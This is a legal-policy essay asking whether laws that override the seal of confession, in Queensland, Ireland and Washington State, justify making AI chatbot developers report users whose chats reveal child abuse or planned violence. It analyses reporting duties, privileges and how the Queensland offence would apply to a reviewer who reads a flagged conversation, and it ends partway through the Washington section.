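# Confession laws as a precedent for making AI developers report dangerous users

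## The argument from the confessional to the chatbot

In the Catholic sacrament of confession, a person tells a priest their sins and asks for forgiveness. Church law forbids the priest ever to reveal what he hears, a rule known as the seal of confession. Some legislatures have nevertheless required priests to report child sexual abuse that they learn about in confession. The Australian state of Queensland passed such a law in 2020. Ireland, whose government announced similar plans in 2011, passed reporting laws in 2012 and 2015 that contain no exemption for confession. Hundreds of millions of people now type private matters into AI chat services. The companies that run these services (the developers) can usually read the conversations and sometimes find evidence of serious harm. The confession laws look like a precedent for making developers report those users, because a state that can override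 the secrecy of confession can presumably override the privacy of a chat.

Suppose a man tells a priest in confession that he has been abusing a child. Church law lets the priest do little more than urge him to stop and refuse absolution if he does not sincerely repent. The Apostolic Penitentiary (2019), the Vatican tribunal responsible for matters of confession, restated that the seal of confession has no exceptions, and that a priest may not even require the man to turn himself in to the police as a condition of absolution. But in Queensland, a priest who does not report the abuse could go to prison.

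Now suppose the man types the same admission into a chatbot. Software flags the conversation as a sign of possible danger, and an employee who, unlike a priest, has taken no vow reads it. US federal law requires the company to report child sexual abuse material, such as images, once it knows of it. If the conversation contains only a written admission, the company largely decides for itself whether to report it.

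The employee can read the admission because the chatbot runs on the developer's servers. On an end-to-end encrypted messaging service such as Signal, only the users' devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read their messages. But a large language model needs more computing power than a phone has, so the user's words must travel to the developer. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, explain that the words ordinarily arrive in a form the developer can read. The developer then usually keeps a copy. Some chatbots are designed to keep conversations unreadable to the developer, which would put them beyond the reach of a duty to report. In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which processes conversations in a sealed-off zone of the server's hardware that Meta's own staff cannot see into, and Heise's *Confer* describes a chatbot that the founder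 of Signal built with a similar aim.

### Six legal positions that are easy to confuse

Public debate tends to run several different rules together under the word "confidentiality". They bind different people, and to different things.

- A privilege is a rule of evidence that lets someone refuse to disclose certain communications to a court. In New South Wales, section 127 of the Evidence Act, which Mondaq's *Queensland to force priests to report child sexual abuse* quotes, entitles clergy to refuse to divulge that a confession took place.
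- A duty of confidence obliges the listener not to pass on what they heard, usually with exceptions. Psychotherapists owe one to their patients.
- A permission to disclose lets the holder of information pass it on and leaves the choice to them. The US Stored Communications Act, which protects email and similar messages, allows a provider to hand over a conversation in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.
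- A reporting duty obliges someone to tell an authority about suspected harm and attaches a penalty or liability to silence. Queensland's *Criminal Code 1899* sets a maximum of three years in prison for an adult who fails, without reasonable excuse, to tell police about a child sexual offence.
- A duty to protect obliges a therapist to take reasonable steps when a patient threatens someone. In California, according to Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, therapists meet it through reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.
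- A duty to search obliges someone to look for evidence of harm. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) defends a version of it, on which a developer that could detect a building pattern of harm to its users, and does not, has already breached its duty of care.

The seal of confession belongs to church law, so it is none of these. In New South Wales, the privilege does not stop a priest from telling the police what he heard in confession, but the seal does. The confession laws leave the seal in place as church law but do not accept it as an excuse for failing to report. Lawyers call an exception for one class of information a carve-out.

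The difference between a permission and a duty matters a good deal in practice. Lior counts 29 US states that require therapists to warn or protect and another 17 that only permit it, so therapists in neighboring states who hear the same threat can be under different rules. American developers are currently in roughly the same position as therapists in those 17 states, allowed to disclose a threat but not required to. Even that permission assumes that a statute written for email covers chatbots. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, leave that question open. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2026) argues that the statute does apply, because courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website's server as electronic communications for over twenty years.

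A reporting duty can also become a duty to search, depending on what counts as knowing. The US rule on child abuse material applies only once the company has actual knowledge. Queensland's offence also covers constructive knowledge, where an adult has gained information that should reasonably have led them to believe a child was being abused. That standard is easy enough to apply to a priest, because he has gained the information only if he heard it. A developer stores millions of conversations that no human has opened. If the law treated everything on its servers as information it had gained, the developer would have to search all of it to comply.

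### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the case for binding developers runs as follows.

1. Preventing serious harm to others can justify overriding a confidential relationship.
2. Legislatures have overridden confidentiality even for religious confession.
3. A chat with an AI has no stronger claim to secrecy than a confession has.
4. Developers hold evidence comparable to what a priest hears.
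5. A reporting duty would prevent enough harm to outweigh its false alarms and the privacy it costs.

Therefore the law should oblige developers to report users whose conversations show evidence of serious harm.

Hardly anyone disputes that preventing grave harm can justify revealing a secret. The Vatican's Apostolic Penitentiary accepts that ordinary professional secrets may be revealed in exceptional cases, when silence is bound to cause very great harm that only the truth can avert. It rejects this exception for sacramental confession. Someone could therefore agree with its entire defence of the seal of confession and still think that a chatbot company should call the police about a dangerous user.

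The claim about legislatures is documented, and Queensland was not the only one to act. The government of the Australian Capital Territory (ACT Government, 2019) proposed a bill to apply a failure-to-report offence to confessions, following a recommendation of the Royal Commission into child sexual abuse. But the premise is only about what legislatures did, so someone who thinks these laws were a mistake can accept it without drawing any conclusion about AI.

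It is harder to compare the secrecy of chats with that of confession, because "claim to secrecy" can mean two things. If it means current legal protection, chats plainly have less. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, finds that nothing resembling professional secrecy covers these services, and the second part of the study describes a chatbot conversation as an ordinary record in law. *Chatbot, The Snitch* (2025), on the legal blog Simple Justice, adds that mistaking a bot for a lawyer or doctor does not make it one. Confiding in someone is not enough to create legal protection, since a neighbour who is told a secret can still testify about it.

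If the phrase means the protection that chats deserve, the weak legal protection they have now doesn't settle the question. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compares a chat thread to a locked diary and argues that the government should need a warrant to read it. DT Next's *Chatbot confessions*, a reprinted New York Times op-ed, goes further and proposes an "AI interaction privilege", modelled on the privileges that protect candour with lawyers, doctors and priests. But it would still require disclosure when the company reasonably believes that a user poses an immediate danger or has already caused harm. So a person can value the privacy of chats highly and still accept some duty to report, and the disagreement is then about where to set the threshold.

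Developers have better evidence than priests in some ways and worse evidence in others. A priest has his memory of a few spoken minutes and may not know who was speaking, while a developer has a written record, an account and often months of context. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, told the New York Times that a real threat is in some ways easier to judge in a chat than in a search query, which can be extremely cryptic (*When chatbots are used to plan violence*, reprinted in The Star). Some of what developers find is very close to what a priest might hear. OpenAI sends supplemental reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for child exploitation, on cases that include the ongoing sexual abuse of children.

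The developer lacks a reason to take the words as true. A penitent goes to confession to admit real wrongdoing, but chatbot users write novels and indulge fantasies, and some, Marple noted, are researchers who invent credible threats to see how the software responds. The text a reviewer sees may look the same in every case.

The last premise is an empirical claim about harms and benefits, and scale makes it difficult to assess. Lior points out in *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* that a therapist sees dozens of patients, while AI platforms have hundreds of millions of users. Across so many people, even a small error rate produces many false positives, meaning flags or reports about people who had done nothing and were not going to. Mike German, a former FBI agent quoted in The Star, warns that more reports might overwhelm the police. People who expect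 to be reported may also stop talking, including people who were looking for help. The first four premises provide no evidence about how large any of these effects would be.

### How far the analogy reaches

Lawyers largely agree on what such a comparison can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* states that "Analogies do not bind". An analogy is one reason among others, and its strength depends on whether the justification for the earlier rule also applies to the new case. Whether two things are alike also depends on the question. For example, knives are like guns if the issue is weapons and like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery.

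The confession laws are a close and powerful analogy on the question of whether secrecy can ever block a reporting duty. Confession is backed by centuries of doctrine and by freedom of religion. If that is not enough to defeat a duty to report child abuse, a developer can hardly rely on a promise of discretion in its terms of service. The argument does show that privacy alone does not put chats beyond the reach of the law.

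The confession laws are only a remote analogy for judging whether a particular reporting duty would work. They put a duty on a single listener who has already heard the words from a person who meant them, and they don't require software to pick out the guilty from millions of innocent speakers. So they cannot show that a duty on developers would produce accurate reports, or that the reports would protect anyone. They also don't support a duty to search, since no one asks priests to look for abusers. The proposal closest to the confessional is the one Lior favours, a narrow duty that begins only after a system has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the flag, because by then the developer, like the priest, knows something about a particular person.

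### Past crimes, planned crimes and risks to oneself

"Evidence of serious harm" covers three kinds of disclosure, and the case for reporting differs with each.

A user may admit to a past crime. Confession laws cover such admissions, and Queensland's offence applies where someone believes that a child sexual offence "is being or has been committed". A report can bring an offender to justice and, where the abuse continues, rescue a child. Existing permissions to report are poorly suited to these admissions. The emergency exception concerns present danger, as does the test for telling the police in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If a man admits to abuse that ended ten years ago and no longer sees any children, his admission seems to meet neither test. Cheon and colleagues list another exception in the US statute, for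 material that a provider obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime. But a company that scans chats on purpose may struggle to show that it obtained the material inadvertently.

A user may describe a planned crime. In a Florida case that TechSpot reported, police stated in an affidavit that a user had repeatedly told ChatGPT of plans to hurt a former girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, and local police then identified the woman and found that the user had been sending her anonymous messages. Reporting a planned crime can prevent the harm altogether, which is the best reason for breaking a confidence. But it depends on predicting whether the user will act, and people describe far more violence than they commit. Most of the current pressure on developers concerns planned crimes. It grew after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, whose perpetrator OpenAI had banned months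 earlier without telling the police. In December 2026, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), a coalition of US prosecutors urged AI companies to do more to keep their services from being used to plan gun violence. Queensland's confession law does not cover future offences, so the therapist's duty to protect is the better model for these cases.

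A user may also be a danger only to themselves. There is then no offender to report, and in most countries suicide is not a crime. Cheon and colleagues recommend sending such cases to crisis support or emergency services and keeping them away from the police, partly because people who fear coercive intervention hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. The confession laws have no bearing on these cases. Lior nonetheless sees reasons to extend a duty to them, and cites a lawsuit over the suicide of a Gemini user whose account Google had allegedly flagged 38 times in five weeks. The warning could go to someone other than the police. Lior suggests that adults, too, might name an emergency contact when they start using a chatbot.

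## What Queensland's 2020 law requires

Queensland's law applies to far more people than priests, although it is known for its effect on religious confession. The *Criminal Code (Child Sexual Offences Reform) and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2020* created two offences. Section 229BC of the Criminal Code makes it an offence for any adult to fail to report a child sexual offence, and section 229BB makes it an offence for people in institutions to fail to protect a child from one. Each section addresses religious confession in one sentence. The Queensland Parliament passed the Act on 8 September 2020, and both offences came into force on 5 July 2021.

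### The duty to report, element by element

The duty falls on any adult, which the Queensland Government (2019), in its notes to the bill of the same name, defined as a person aged 18 or over. It applies regardless of the adult's training, profession or connection with the child. The inquiry behind the law had proposed a narrower duty. Australia's five-year Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse recommended in *Criminal justice* (2017) an offence only for the owners, managers, staff and volunteers of institutions that look after children. The government's consultation draft also kept to institutions. The Queensland Law Society (2021), in *Mandatory reporting requirements under section 229BC of the Criminal Code Act 1899*, a letter to the Attorney-General with an earlier submission attached, preferred that draft because training people to recognise abuse is feasible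 for an institution's staff but not for the whole population.

The duty begins once an adult has learned something that gives them good reason to believe, and does make them believe, that an offence is happening or has happened. It also begins if the adult does not believe this but a reasonable person with the same information would. It therefore applies to a teacher who hears a detailed account from a pupil and believes it, and also to one who hears the same account and prefers not to think about it.

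The Royal Commission had wanted something like the second test. In its factsheet *Failure to report offence*, it explained that several senior figures in institutions had denied ever suspecting abuse, in circumstances that made the denials very difficult to accept. Under its version, suspicion would have been enough to trigger the duty to report, whereas Queensland requires belief. But someone who suspected nothing would have been guilty only if they had fallen far short of what a reasonable person would do. Queensland's law makes no such allowance for ordinary carelessness.

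Both tests depend on information that has reached the adult. A court would ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from that information, so section 229BC does not require adults to look for more.

The information must concern a sexual offence against a child by another adult (someone 18 or over). Such offences include rape, sexual assault, and making, distributing or possessing child exploitation material. They also include grooming, so an adult who has started to win the trust of a child or parent in order to abuse the child has already committed a reportable offence. An intention alone is not reportable, and neither are beatings, neglect or a planned shooting. The child must have been under 16 at the time, or 16 or 17 with an impairment of the mind. Abuse from decades ago counts if the reporting adult learned of it on or after 5 July 2021.

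The adult must tell a police officer as soon as reasonably practicable. Telling a bishop or a manager doesn't meet the requirement. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, but an adult with a reasonable excuse commits no offence, and Queensland's Criminal Code lists four such excuses:

- The adult reasonably believes that the police already have the information.
- The adult has reported it under the state's child protection, education or youth justice laws, or reasonably believes that someone else has done so or will.
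- The adult learned of the abuse after the victim had grown up, and reasonably believes that the victim does not want the police to know.
- The adult reasonably believes that a report would endanger someone other than the alleged offender, and silence is a reasonable response.

The list of excuses is not exhaustive, so a court could accept others, but the defendant has to establish the excuse. The Queensland Government acknowledged that this reverses the usual onus of proof and defended it by arguing that often only the defendant knows the relevant facts. The Law Society objected that the usual onus is a cornerstone of the legal system.

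Anyone who discloses such information to the police in good faith is immune from civil, criminal and administrative liability for doing so. The law therefore gives people a strong incentive to report, since silence can lead to prison and an honest mistake carries very little risk. The Queensland Law Society warned that the volume of reports could overburden the police and make the important ones hard to find. In its *Explanatory notes for SL 2021 No. 40* (2021), the government said that more reports and prosecutions were likely, but that it did not know how many.

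### What the confession clause changed

Under subsection 3 of section 229BC, the duty to report applies even if the adult gained the information during, or in connection with, a religious confession. The Queensland Parliament defined a religious confession as one that a cleric hears in a professional role and that follows the ritual of the cleric's own church or denomination. The clause therefore applies beyond the Catholic Church, and it covers a child who mentions in confession that an adult has abused them, as well as an abuser who confesses.

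The Royal Commission had recommended that legislatures exclude any existing "excuse, protection or privilege" for confession. Subsection 3 provides only that information from the confessional counts as information for the purposes of the offence. It does not expressly rule out the seal of confession as a reasonable excuse, and the list of excuses is open, so a priest on trial could argue that obedience to the seal was his excuse. I expect a court would reject that argument, because accepting it would leave subsection 3 with almost no effect.

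Queensland had no statutory privilege for confession to abolish, and Taylor (2004) reported in *Go Home and Pray* that the state's courts would admit evidence of what priests had heard. The 2020 Act made it a crime for the priest to stay silent. Before the reform, a priest was in a position quite close to that of a chatbot company now, with no privilege to rely on and, for most of what it learns, no obligation to speak.

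Section 229BB requires more than reporting, but it applies to fewer people. It covers adults associated with an institution, such as a school, church or sports club, who know of a significant risk that another adult will commit a sexual offence against a child in an institution's care. The other adult must be associated with an institution or be one of certain home-based carers. Those who have the power or responsibility to reduce or remove the risk, and wilfully or negligently fail to, face up to five years in prison. Unlike section 229BC, the section therefore covers future offences.

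Section 229BB also conflicts more sharply with the seal. IICSA's *The seal of the confessional*, part of the report of the child abuse inquiry for England and Wales, quotes the Catholic teaching that a priest "can make no use of knowledge that confession gives him". Under that teaching, a priest who runs a school and hears a teacher confess to abuse is not even allowed to move the teacher away from children. Leaving the teacher in place could be a crime under section 229BB.

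### Why the Royal Commission included confession

Criminal law rarely punishes people for failing to report what someone else did. The Royal Commission thought child sexual abuse justified an exception because victims find it hard to disclose the abuse, children are vulnerable, and abusers may have many victims and continue for years. Those reasons apply equally when the abuser has told a chatbot, but less to most other crimes a user might mention, where the victim is an adult who can go to the police.

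The Commission then relied on witnesses' accounts to decide whether to exempt confession. Witnesses described a number of cases in which victims or abusers had disclosed abuse in confession. They also said that some abusers who confessed abused again, then returned to seek forgiveness again.

In an extreme account of this pattern, Queensland priest Michael McArdle claimed in an affidavit that he had made more than 1,500 confessions of child abuse to about 30 priests over 25 years. The Daily Telegraph (2004) quoted him as saying that after each confession he felt "like a magic wand had been waved over me". ABC News reported in *Catholic priest 'confessed 1,500 times to abusing children'* that he went to prison for six years on 62 charges involving 14 boys and two girls.

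The figure of 1,500 comes from McArdle himself, who had some reason to spread the blame. Even if the true number was far smaller, many priests had a chance to stop him and did not. It is less clear whether a reporting duty would have stopped him. McArdle could confess week after week because he knew that none of the priests would report him, and under a reporting law he might have kept quiet.

### The Catholic objections and the Anglican exception

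Australia's Catholic bishops and religious orders replied in 2018 that they accepted or supported 98 per cent of the Commission's recommendations. They refused the one on the seal of confession, which they called "contrary to our faith and inimical to religious liberty" (quoted in Molloy 2018). The Commission had already addressed religious liberty. It agreed that people must be free to practise their religion, but noted that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows limits that are necessary to protect the rights of others. It also admitted that clergy might have to choose between the civil law and their duty as confessors (quoted in Scoop's *Breaking the Seal*).

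The Commission's answer shows that the state may limit religious practice in principle. But the limit must be "necessary", and one that protected no children would be hard to call that. The Law Society reported that some of its members doubted the reform would protect children. It also argued that the clause was inconsistent with the protection of religion in Queensland's Human Rights Act.

The bishops' other main objection was that breaking the seal might make children "less safe" (Church Times, 2018). They argued that abusers would be less likely to confess, so the priest would lose the chance to urge them to go to the police or to help a victim find safety. The Commission's evidence of repeat confessions counts against this, because whatever the priests said in those cases had not stopped the abuse. But the Commission was investigating abuse that institutions had failed to stop, so its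 evidence was much less likely to include abusers whom a priest had persuaded to surrender.

To make persuasion more effective, the Commission recommended that the bishops ask the Holy See whether a priest can and should withhold absolution until an abuser reports himself to the authorities, according to the National Catholic Reporter. The Apostolic Penitentiary's 2019 note rules out making absolution depend on this. The Commission also recommended that the bishops ask whether the seal covers a child's disclosure of having been abused. At least one Catholic bishop had told the Commission that it does not, because the abuse is not the child's sin. If he is right, church law and section 229BC conflict less.

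A priest may not know who the penitent is, since a screen may separate them and the penitent need not give a name. Section 229BC still applies, because it requires an adult who believes an offence has occurred to disclose the information they have, even if they do not know who committed it. A priest who knows only that some man in the parish is abusing a nephew would have to report that much. The police might be able to do little with that information, but an AI developer could usually give them more.

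The Anglican Church of Australia had already changed its own rule in 2014, when its General Synod voted to remove absolute confidentiality from confessions of serious crimes, including child abuse. An abuse survivor's submission to the Queensland Parliament, *Catholic doctrine of Seal of Confession is not incompatible* (2020), urged Catholics to find a similar accommodation. The survivor argued that someone who will not admit their crimes to the police is not truly penitent, so they have made no real confession for the seal to protect. Catholic law already requires people who confess to one kind of false accusation to retract it before they can receive absolution. The Apostolic Penitentiary's position rules out the survivor's reading. But the Anglican change shows that a church can keep confession while giving up secrecy for some crimes, which weakens any general claim that it can't.

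Enforcing the clause against a Catholic priest would be difficult because usually only the priest and the penitent know what was said. The priest will not repeat it, and an abuser has little reason to, so a prosecution would probably depend on a victim who had spoken in confession as a child, or on an abuser who later described his confessions, as McArdle did. A duty on developers would be far easier to enforce, because a developer keeps a written copy of the conversation and may also have a record of which employee opened it.

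### Which confidences survived

On 25 June 2021, ten days before the offence took effect, the Queensland Law Society wrote to the Attorney-General about its members' fear that they would have to report their own clients.

According to the government's notes, the new offences leave every privilege other than confession intact, including legal professional privilege and the privilege against self-incrimination. The Act does not say this expressly. But Australian courts do not treat a statute as overriding legal professional privilege unless it does so clearly or by necessary implication, and section 229BC does not mention that privilege.

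Legal professional privilege covers only part of what solicitors must keep confidential. The notes did not deal with conversations that are confidential but not privileged. The Law Society thought that solicitors might have to warn clients at the outset that certain disclosures would go to the police, which it called "impractical and unworkable", and it asked for official guidance.

| Confidence | Whether it excuses silence under section 229BC |
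|---|---|
| Religious confession | No, on the natural reading of subsection 3 |
| Legal professional privilege | Yes, according to the government's notes |
| Privilege against self-incrimination | Yes, according to the government's notes |
| A lawyer's wider duty of confidence | Unclear, and the subject of the Law Society's letter |
| A company's promise of privacy to its users | Not a listed excuse |

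Queensland's law complicates the argument that if confession lost its protection, weaker confidences must lose theirs too. It overrode confession but kept the lawyer's privilege, presumably because the courts depend on people speaking frankly to their lawyers, and not because that privilege is older or more sacred. Someone who wants to protect chats could therefore accept the confession clause and argue that asking a chatbot about one's legal position is more like consulting a solicitor. That argument would need new legislation to succeed in Queensland, because the exceptions cover existing privileges and chats do not have one.

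In its January 2020 submission, the Law Society warned that removing protection from confession would set a precedent for restricting legal privilege later. Judging by the text of the Act, no such restriction has followed.

### Whether the law already binds an AI company's reviewer

Suppose an AI developer employs a reviewer in Brisbane, who reads a conversation that software has flagged. In it, a user, apparently a man in his forties in the same city, describes abusing his partner's nine-year-old daughter and worries that she will tell someone.

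Section 229BC very probably applies, because the reviewer is an adult who has gained information about a sexual offence against a child under 16, apparently by another adult. If the account is detailed and consistent enough for a reasonable person to believe it, the reviewer must tell the police or risk up to three years in prison. This has been the law since July 2021, and it would apply equally to a neighbour or a hairdresser who heard the story. The clause about confessions to priests is irrelevant here, so the general duty on adults is the better precedent for AI in cases of child sexual abuse in Queensland.

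The reviewer's best defence would be that the conversation looked like fiction, for example because the user had asked for help with a novel or the details kept changing. But assuming fiction whenever there is doubt is risky, because under the second test of belief a jury could decide that the reviewer ought to have believed the account. A confidentiality agreement with the employer is not a listed excuse, and the immunity for good-faith reports protects a reviewer who breaks the agreement by reporting. Telling a manager is not enough unless the reviewer reasonably believes that the police have the information, or another excuse applies. A report to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation might not qualify either, because the clearinghouse is not a police officer, though a court could well accept such a report as a reasonable excuse.

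The model that held the conversation has no duty to report, because it is not a person aged 18 or over. The company probably has no duty either, because an age limit makes sense only for human beings and the law refers to organisations explicitly elsewhere. Section 229BB defines an institution as "an entity, other than an individual", but places criminal liability on adults associated with the institution. A chatbot company with teenage users might count as an institution under that definition, since it provides services to children. Section 229BB would still not cover the man in the example, though, because he is a user and does not work for or run an institution, and the girl is not in an institution's care.

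Under section 229BC, an employee who reads the admission could go to prison for ignoring it. But if software flags the admission and no human opens it, no adult has gained the information, so nobody has a duty to report. A company could therefore protect its staff by having fewer people read flagged conversations. A law for developers modelled on section 229BC would have to place the duty on the company and specify whether an automated flag counts as knowledge.

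Section 229BC also has geographic limits. The Queensland Government explained that a "child sexual offence" does not include one committed outside the state, so the Brisbane reviewer has no duty to report if the man and the child live in Ohio. If the abuse takes place in Brisbane and the reviewer works in California, whether the duty applies depends on sections 12 to 14 of the Criminal Code, which extend Queensland's criminal law to some people and omissions outside the state where there is a sufficient connection. A court would have to decide whether a failure to report from an office in California is sufficiently connected to Queensland, and the state would then have to obtain custody of the reviewer.

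The US Stored Communications Act may also forbid the Californian reviewer from reporting, if it covers chatbots and none of its exceptions applies. Queensland's immunity for good-faith reports cannot protect anyone from liability under American federal law. The open list of excuses would probably help, since a Queensland court might accept a foreign legal prohibition as a reasonable excuse for not reporting.

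## Ireland's proposals and Washington State's 2025 law

Queensland abolished the secrecy of confession, but Ireland did not, although it is commonly believed to have done so. Irish ministers announced in 2011 that priests would have to report what they heard in confession, but neither of the two Acts that followed mentions confession, and the first leaves the courts to decide whether a priest may stay silent. Washington State passed a law in 2025 that overrode the secrecy of confession, but a federal court blocked that provision before it took effect.

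### What Irish ministers promised

On 13 July 2011 the Irish government released the report of an official inquiry into how the Catholic diocese of Cloyne had handled complaints of abuse by clergy. Hutchinson (2011) noted in Canada's National Post that the report led to calls for a law against the secrecy of the confessional. Also on 13 July, Minister for Justice Alan Shatter published an outline of a bill to make it a crime to withhold information about serious offences against children, according to the Ombudsman for Children (2011), an independent office that advises on legislation. Shatter, Prime Minister Enda Kenny and Minister for Children Frances Fitzgerald all said that confession would not be exempt.

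The Association of Catholic Priests replied that its members would not break the seal. The Irish priest Brendan Hoban argued in *Brendan Hoban on the debate over the Seal of Confession* that the secrecy of confession outweighs any form of professional confidentiality. The Department of Justice conceded that priests might keep their right to secrecy in civil cases and that its extent in criminal cases was "unclear", according to the National Catholic Register's *Irish Bishop Reaffirms Seal of Confession Amid Legal Controversy*.

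Shatter came to describe confession as a side issue. During the 2012 debates on the bill in Seanad Éireann, the upper house of parliament, he said that confession had played no part in the cases examined by the major Irish inquiries, including Cloyne. Victims and their relatives had complained openly to church authorities, who had not told the police. The Irish evidence therefore gave good grounds for a general reporting duty but very little reason to override the seal. Australia's Royal Commission, by contrast, heard from witnesses about abuse that victims or abusers had disclosed in confession.

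### What the 2012 Act requires

Shatter's bill became the Criminal Justice (Withholding of Information on Offences against Children and Vulnerable Persons) Act 2012, which came into force on 1 August that year. The Law Reform Commission's consolidated text, updated to May 2025, does not mention confession or clergy.

The main offence is withholding information about a listed crime against a child. Anyone who knows or believes that someone else has committed such a crime, and has information that they know or believe might materially help to catch, prosecute or convict the offender, must tell the police as soon as practicable unless they have a reasonable excuse. The listed crimes include sexual offences, murder, abduction, cruelty and assault causing harm. The maximum penalty rises with the seriousness of the crime, from three years in prison to ten. A parallel offence covers crimes against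 vulnerable adults.

The Irish offence requires more knowledge than section 229BC in Queensland, which also covers people who should have believed that abuse had occurred. Shatter assured senators that nobody would have to pass on rumours or vague suspicions. A priest who cannot identify a penitent might escape the Irish duty, because he may have no information that would help the police find that person.

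The Act provides four main defences:

- The victim did not want the police to know. The Act presumes that a child under 14 cannot form a view on this.
- A parent or guardian of such a child decided against a report, on reasonable grounds and in the child's interests. This defence is not available if the parent or guardian is a relative of the suspected offender.
- A doctor, nurse, psychologist or social worker who was treating the victim decided against a report to protect the victim's health and well-being.
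- A worker at a counselling organisation approved by the minister made the same decision.

All four exist so that victims can seek help without setting off a police investigation. Anyone, including a priest, could use the first if a 15-year-old victim asked them to say nothing. None of them protects a priest who has heard an abuser's confession.

A priest's protection, if he has any, comes from section 2(4), which preserves any right or privilege that entitles a person to refuse to disclose information in criminal proceedings. Frank Cranmer wrote in Law & Religion UK's *Articles 8 & 9 and the "seal of the confessional"* (2013) that the government had "finessed the issue". The ministers kept their promise in that the Act contains no exemption for confession, but nothing in it stops a court from finding one in older law. When senators pressed him, Shatter said that a priest who had known for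 years about a serial abuser could face prosecution and might well put up a defence, and that the Supreme Court would then decide.

The Ombudsman for Children (2012) warned that the courts would be entitled to treat a priest's privilege as overriding the new offence, and recommended that the bill expressly override the privilege. The Journal's *New law on disclosing child abuse may not apply to priests* reported that the Irish parliament's library had told members that the bill left the privilege in place. Parliament passed the Act without the Ombudsman's amendment.

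The Act may already apply to some AI developers. It binds "a person", with no age limit, and in Irish law that word ordinarily includes companies. A reviewer in a developer's Dublin office who read a credible admission of child abuse would be in much the same position as one in Brisbane, except that the company might also have to report it. Neither the reviewer nor the company could rely on section 2(4), since no privilege covers chats. As in Queensland, an automated flag that nobody had opened would probably not create a duty to report.

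### Whether the priest's privilege survives

The privilege that Shatter left to the courts comes from the High Court's *Cook v Carroll* (1945), a case that did not involve confession. A young woman said that a man had seduced her, and a parish priest met with both of them in his house. Her mother later sued the man for damages. The priest refused to testify about the meeting, and Mr Justice Gavan Duffy held that he was entitled to refuse. The judge also held that the parishioners could not waive the privilege without the priest's consent.

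He relied partly on the Irish Constitution, which then recognised the "special position" of the Catholic Church. He also applied four conditions that the American scholar John Henry Wigmore had proposed for recognising a privilege:

1. The people spoke in confidence that nobody would disclose what they said.
2. Their relationship depends on that confidence.
3. The community believes that the relationship deserves careful protection.
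4. Disclosure would damage the relationship more than it would help to decide the case correctly.

Shatter argued that the ruling lost its legal basis in 1972, when voters removed the Church's special position from the Constitution. He added that a modern court applying Wigmore's conditions would hardly rank a priest's confidences above the safety of children. The second argument is stronger because, as the Ombudsman pointed out, Gavan Duffy ultimately decided the case on Wigmore's conditions, which do not depend on the repealed article.

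In 1999, another High Court judge had cast doubt on Shatter's first argument, after the Church of Scientology claimed a similar privilege for its counselling. The Irish Times' *Probable privilege of the confessional cannot be extended to scientology counselling* reported Mr Justice Geoghegan's view that Gavan Duffy's remarks about confession and the Constitution had confused the issue. But Geoghegan also thought it reasonable for the courts to have revived an old common-law protection for the seal, though he noted that this was only an opinion. Shatter read the passage aloud to the senators, although it weakened his case.

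Judges still cite *Cook v Carroll*. According to vLex's *R v R*, the Supreme Court referred to it in June 2023, in a case involving a newspaper, as an authority that Irish courts had applied. The Ombudsman read the cases as allowing a priest to withhold what he heard in confession, but this was uncertain because none of them had concerned a serious offence against a child. The privilege therefore probably survives in civil cases but might not survive a prosecution under the 2012 Act, so it remains unclear whether an Irish priest commits a crime by staying silent.

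### The Children First Act and its missing penalty

Ireland's second statute, the *Children First Act 2015*, requires "mandated persons" to report harm to children. These include doctors, teachers, social workers and any "member of the clergy (howsoever described)". Under provisions that came into force in December 2017, they must tell the Child and Family Agency (Tusla) if their work gives them reasonable grounds to suspect that a child has been harmed, is being harmed or is at risk of harm. Harm includes serious neglect. Reasonable suspicion is a much lower threshold than the knowledge or belief that the 2012 Act requires.

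The Act has no exception for confession and no clause that preserves privileges. The 2012 Act, which punishes people for staying silent, preserves whatever privilege priests have. Read literally, the later Act obliges a priest to report what a penitent tells him, but it sets no penalty for failing to do so. The government's 2012 draft of the later Act would have made some failures an offence, according to the Ombudsman's advice of that year, but the final version dropped this. It does set a maximum of six months in prison for people who leak information that Tusla shares with them during an assessment.

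The Court of Appeal narrowed the 2015 Act further on 8 December 2023 (the date given in *Adult Retrospective Disclosures of Childhood Abuse*, a note from Ireland's health service, the HSE). The director of a counselling service had challenged an HSE policy that required counsellors to report abuse that adult clients had suffered as children. As Daly explains in *Mandatory reporting clarification from Court of Appeal on historic disclosures of harm*, the High Court had upheld the policy's reading of the Act in 2022. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, holding that "child" means someone who is under 18 when the mandated person learns of the harm. A counsellor must still report if the adult's account gives reasonable grounds to suspect that a child is at risk now.

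A priest who hears about abuse from decades ago likewise has no duty under the 2015 Act if the victim is now an adult and he has no reason to suspect a present risk, although the 2012 Act could still apply. Counsellors had also argued that the stricter rule would lead to fewer reports, because clients who expected to be reported would stop coming.

### Washington's law and the unequal-treatment objection

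Until 2025, Washington's clergy had to report child abuse only if they had reasonable cause to believe that someone they supervised in an organisation had abused a child. Even then, they were exempt if they had learned of it through a privileged communication such as confession. Supporters of Senate Bill 5375 saw this as a loophole. According to Canopy Forum's *Washington State and the Priest-Penitent Privilege Redux*, the bill's sponsor cited a federal study in which Washington was one of the few jurisdictions that did not require clergy to report.

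Governor Bob Ferguson signed the bill in May 2025, and it was due to take effect on 27 July. It added clergy of every faith to the state's list of mandatory reporters and removed their exemption for privileged communications. Clergy who failed to report could face a civil lawsuit, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) lists penalties of up to 364 days in jail and a fine of $5,000.

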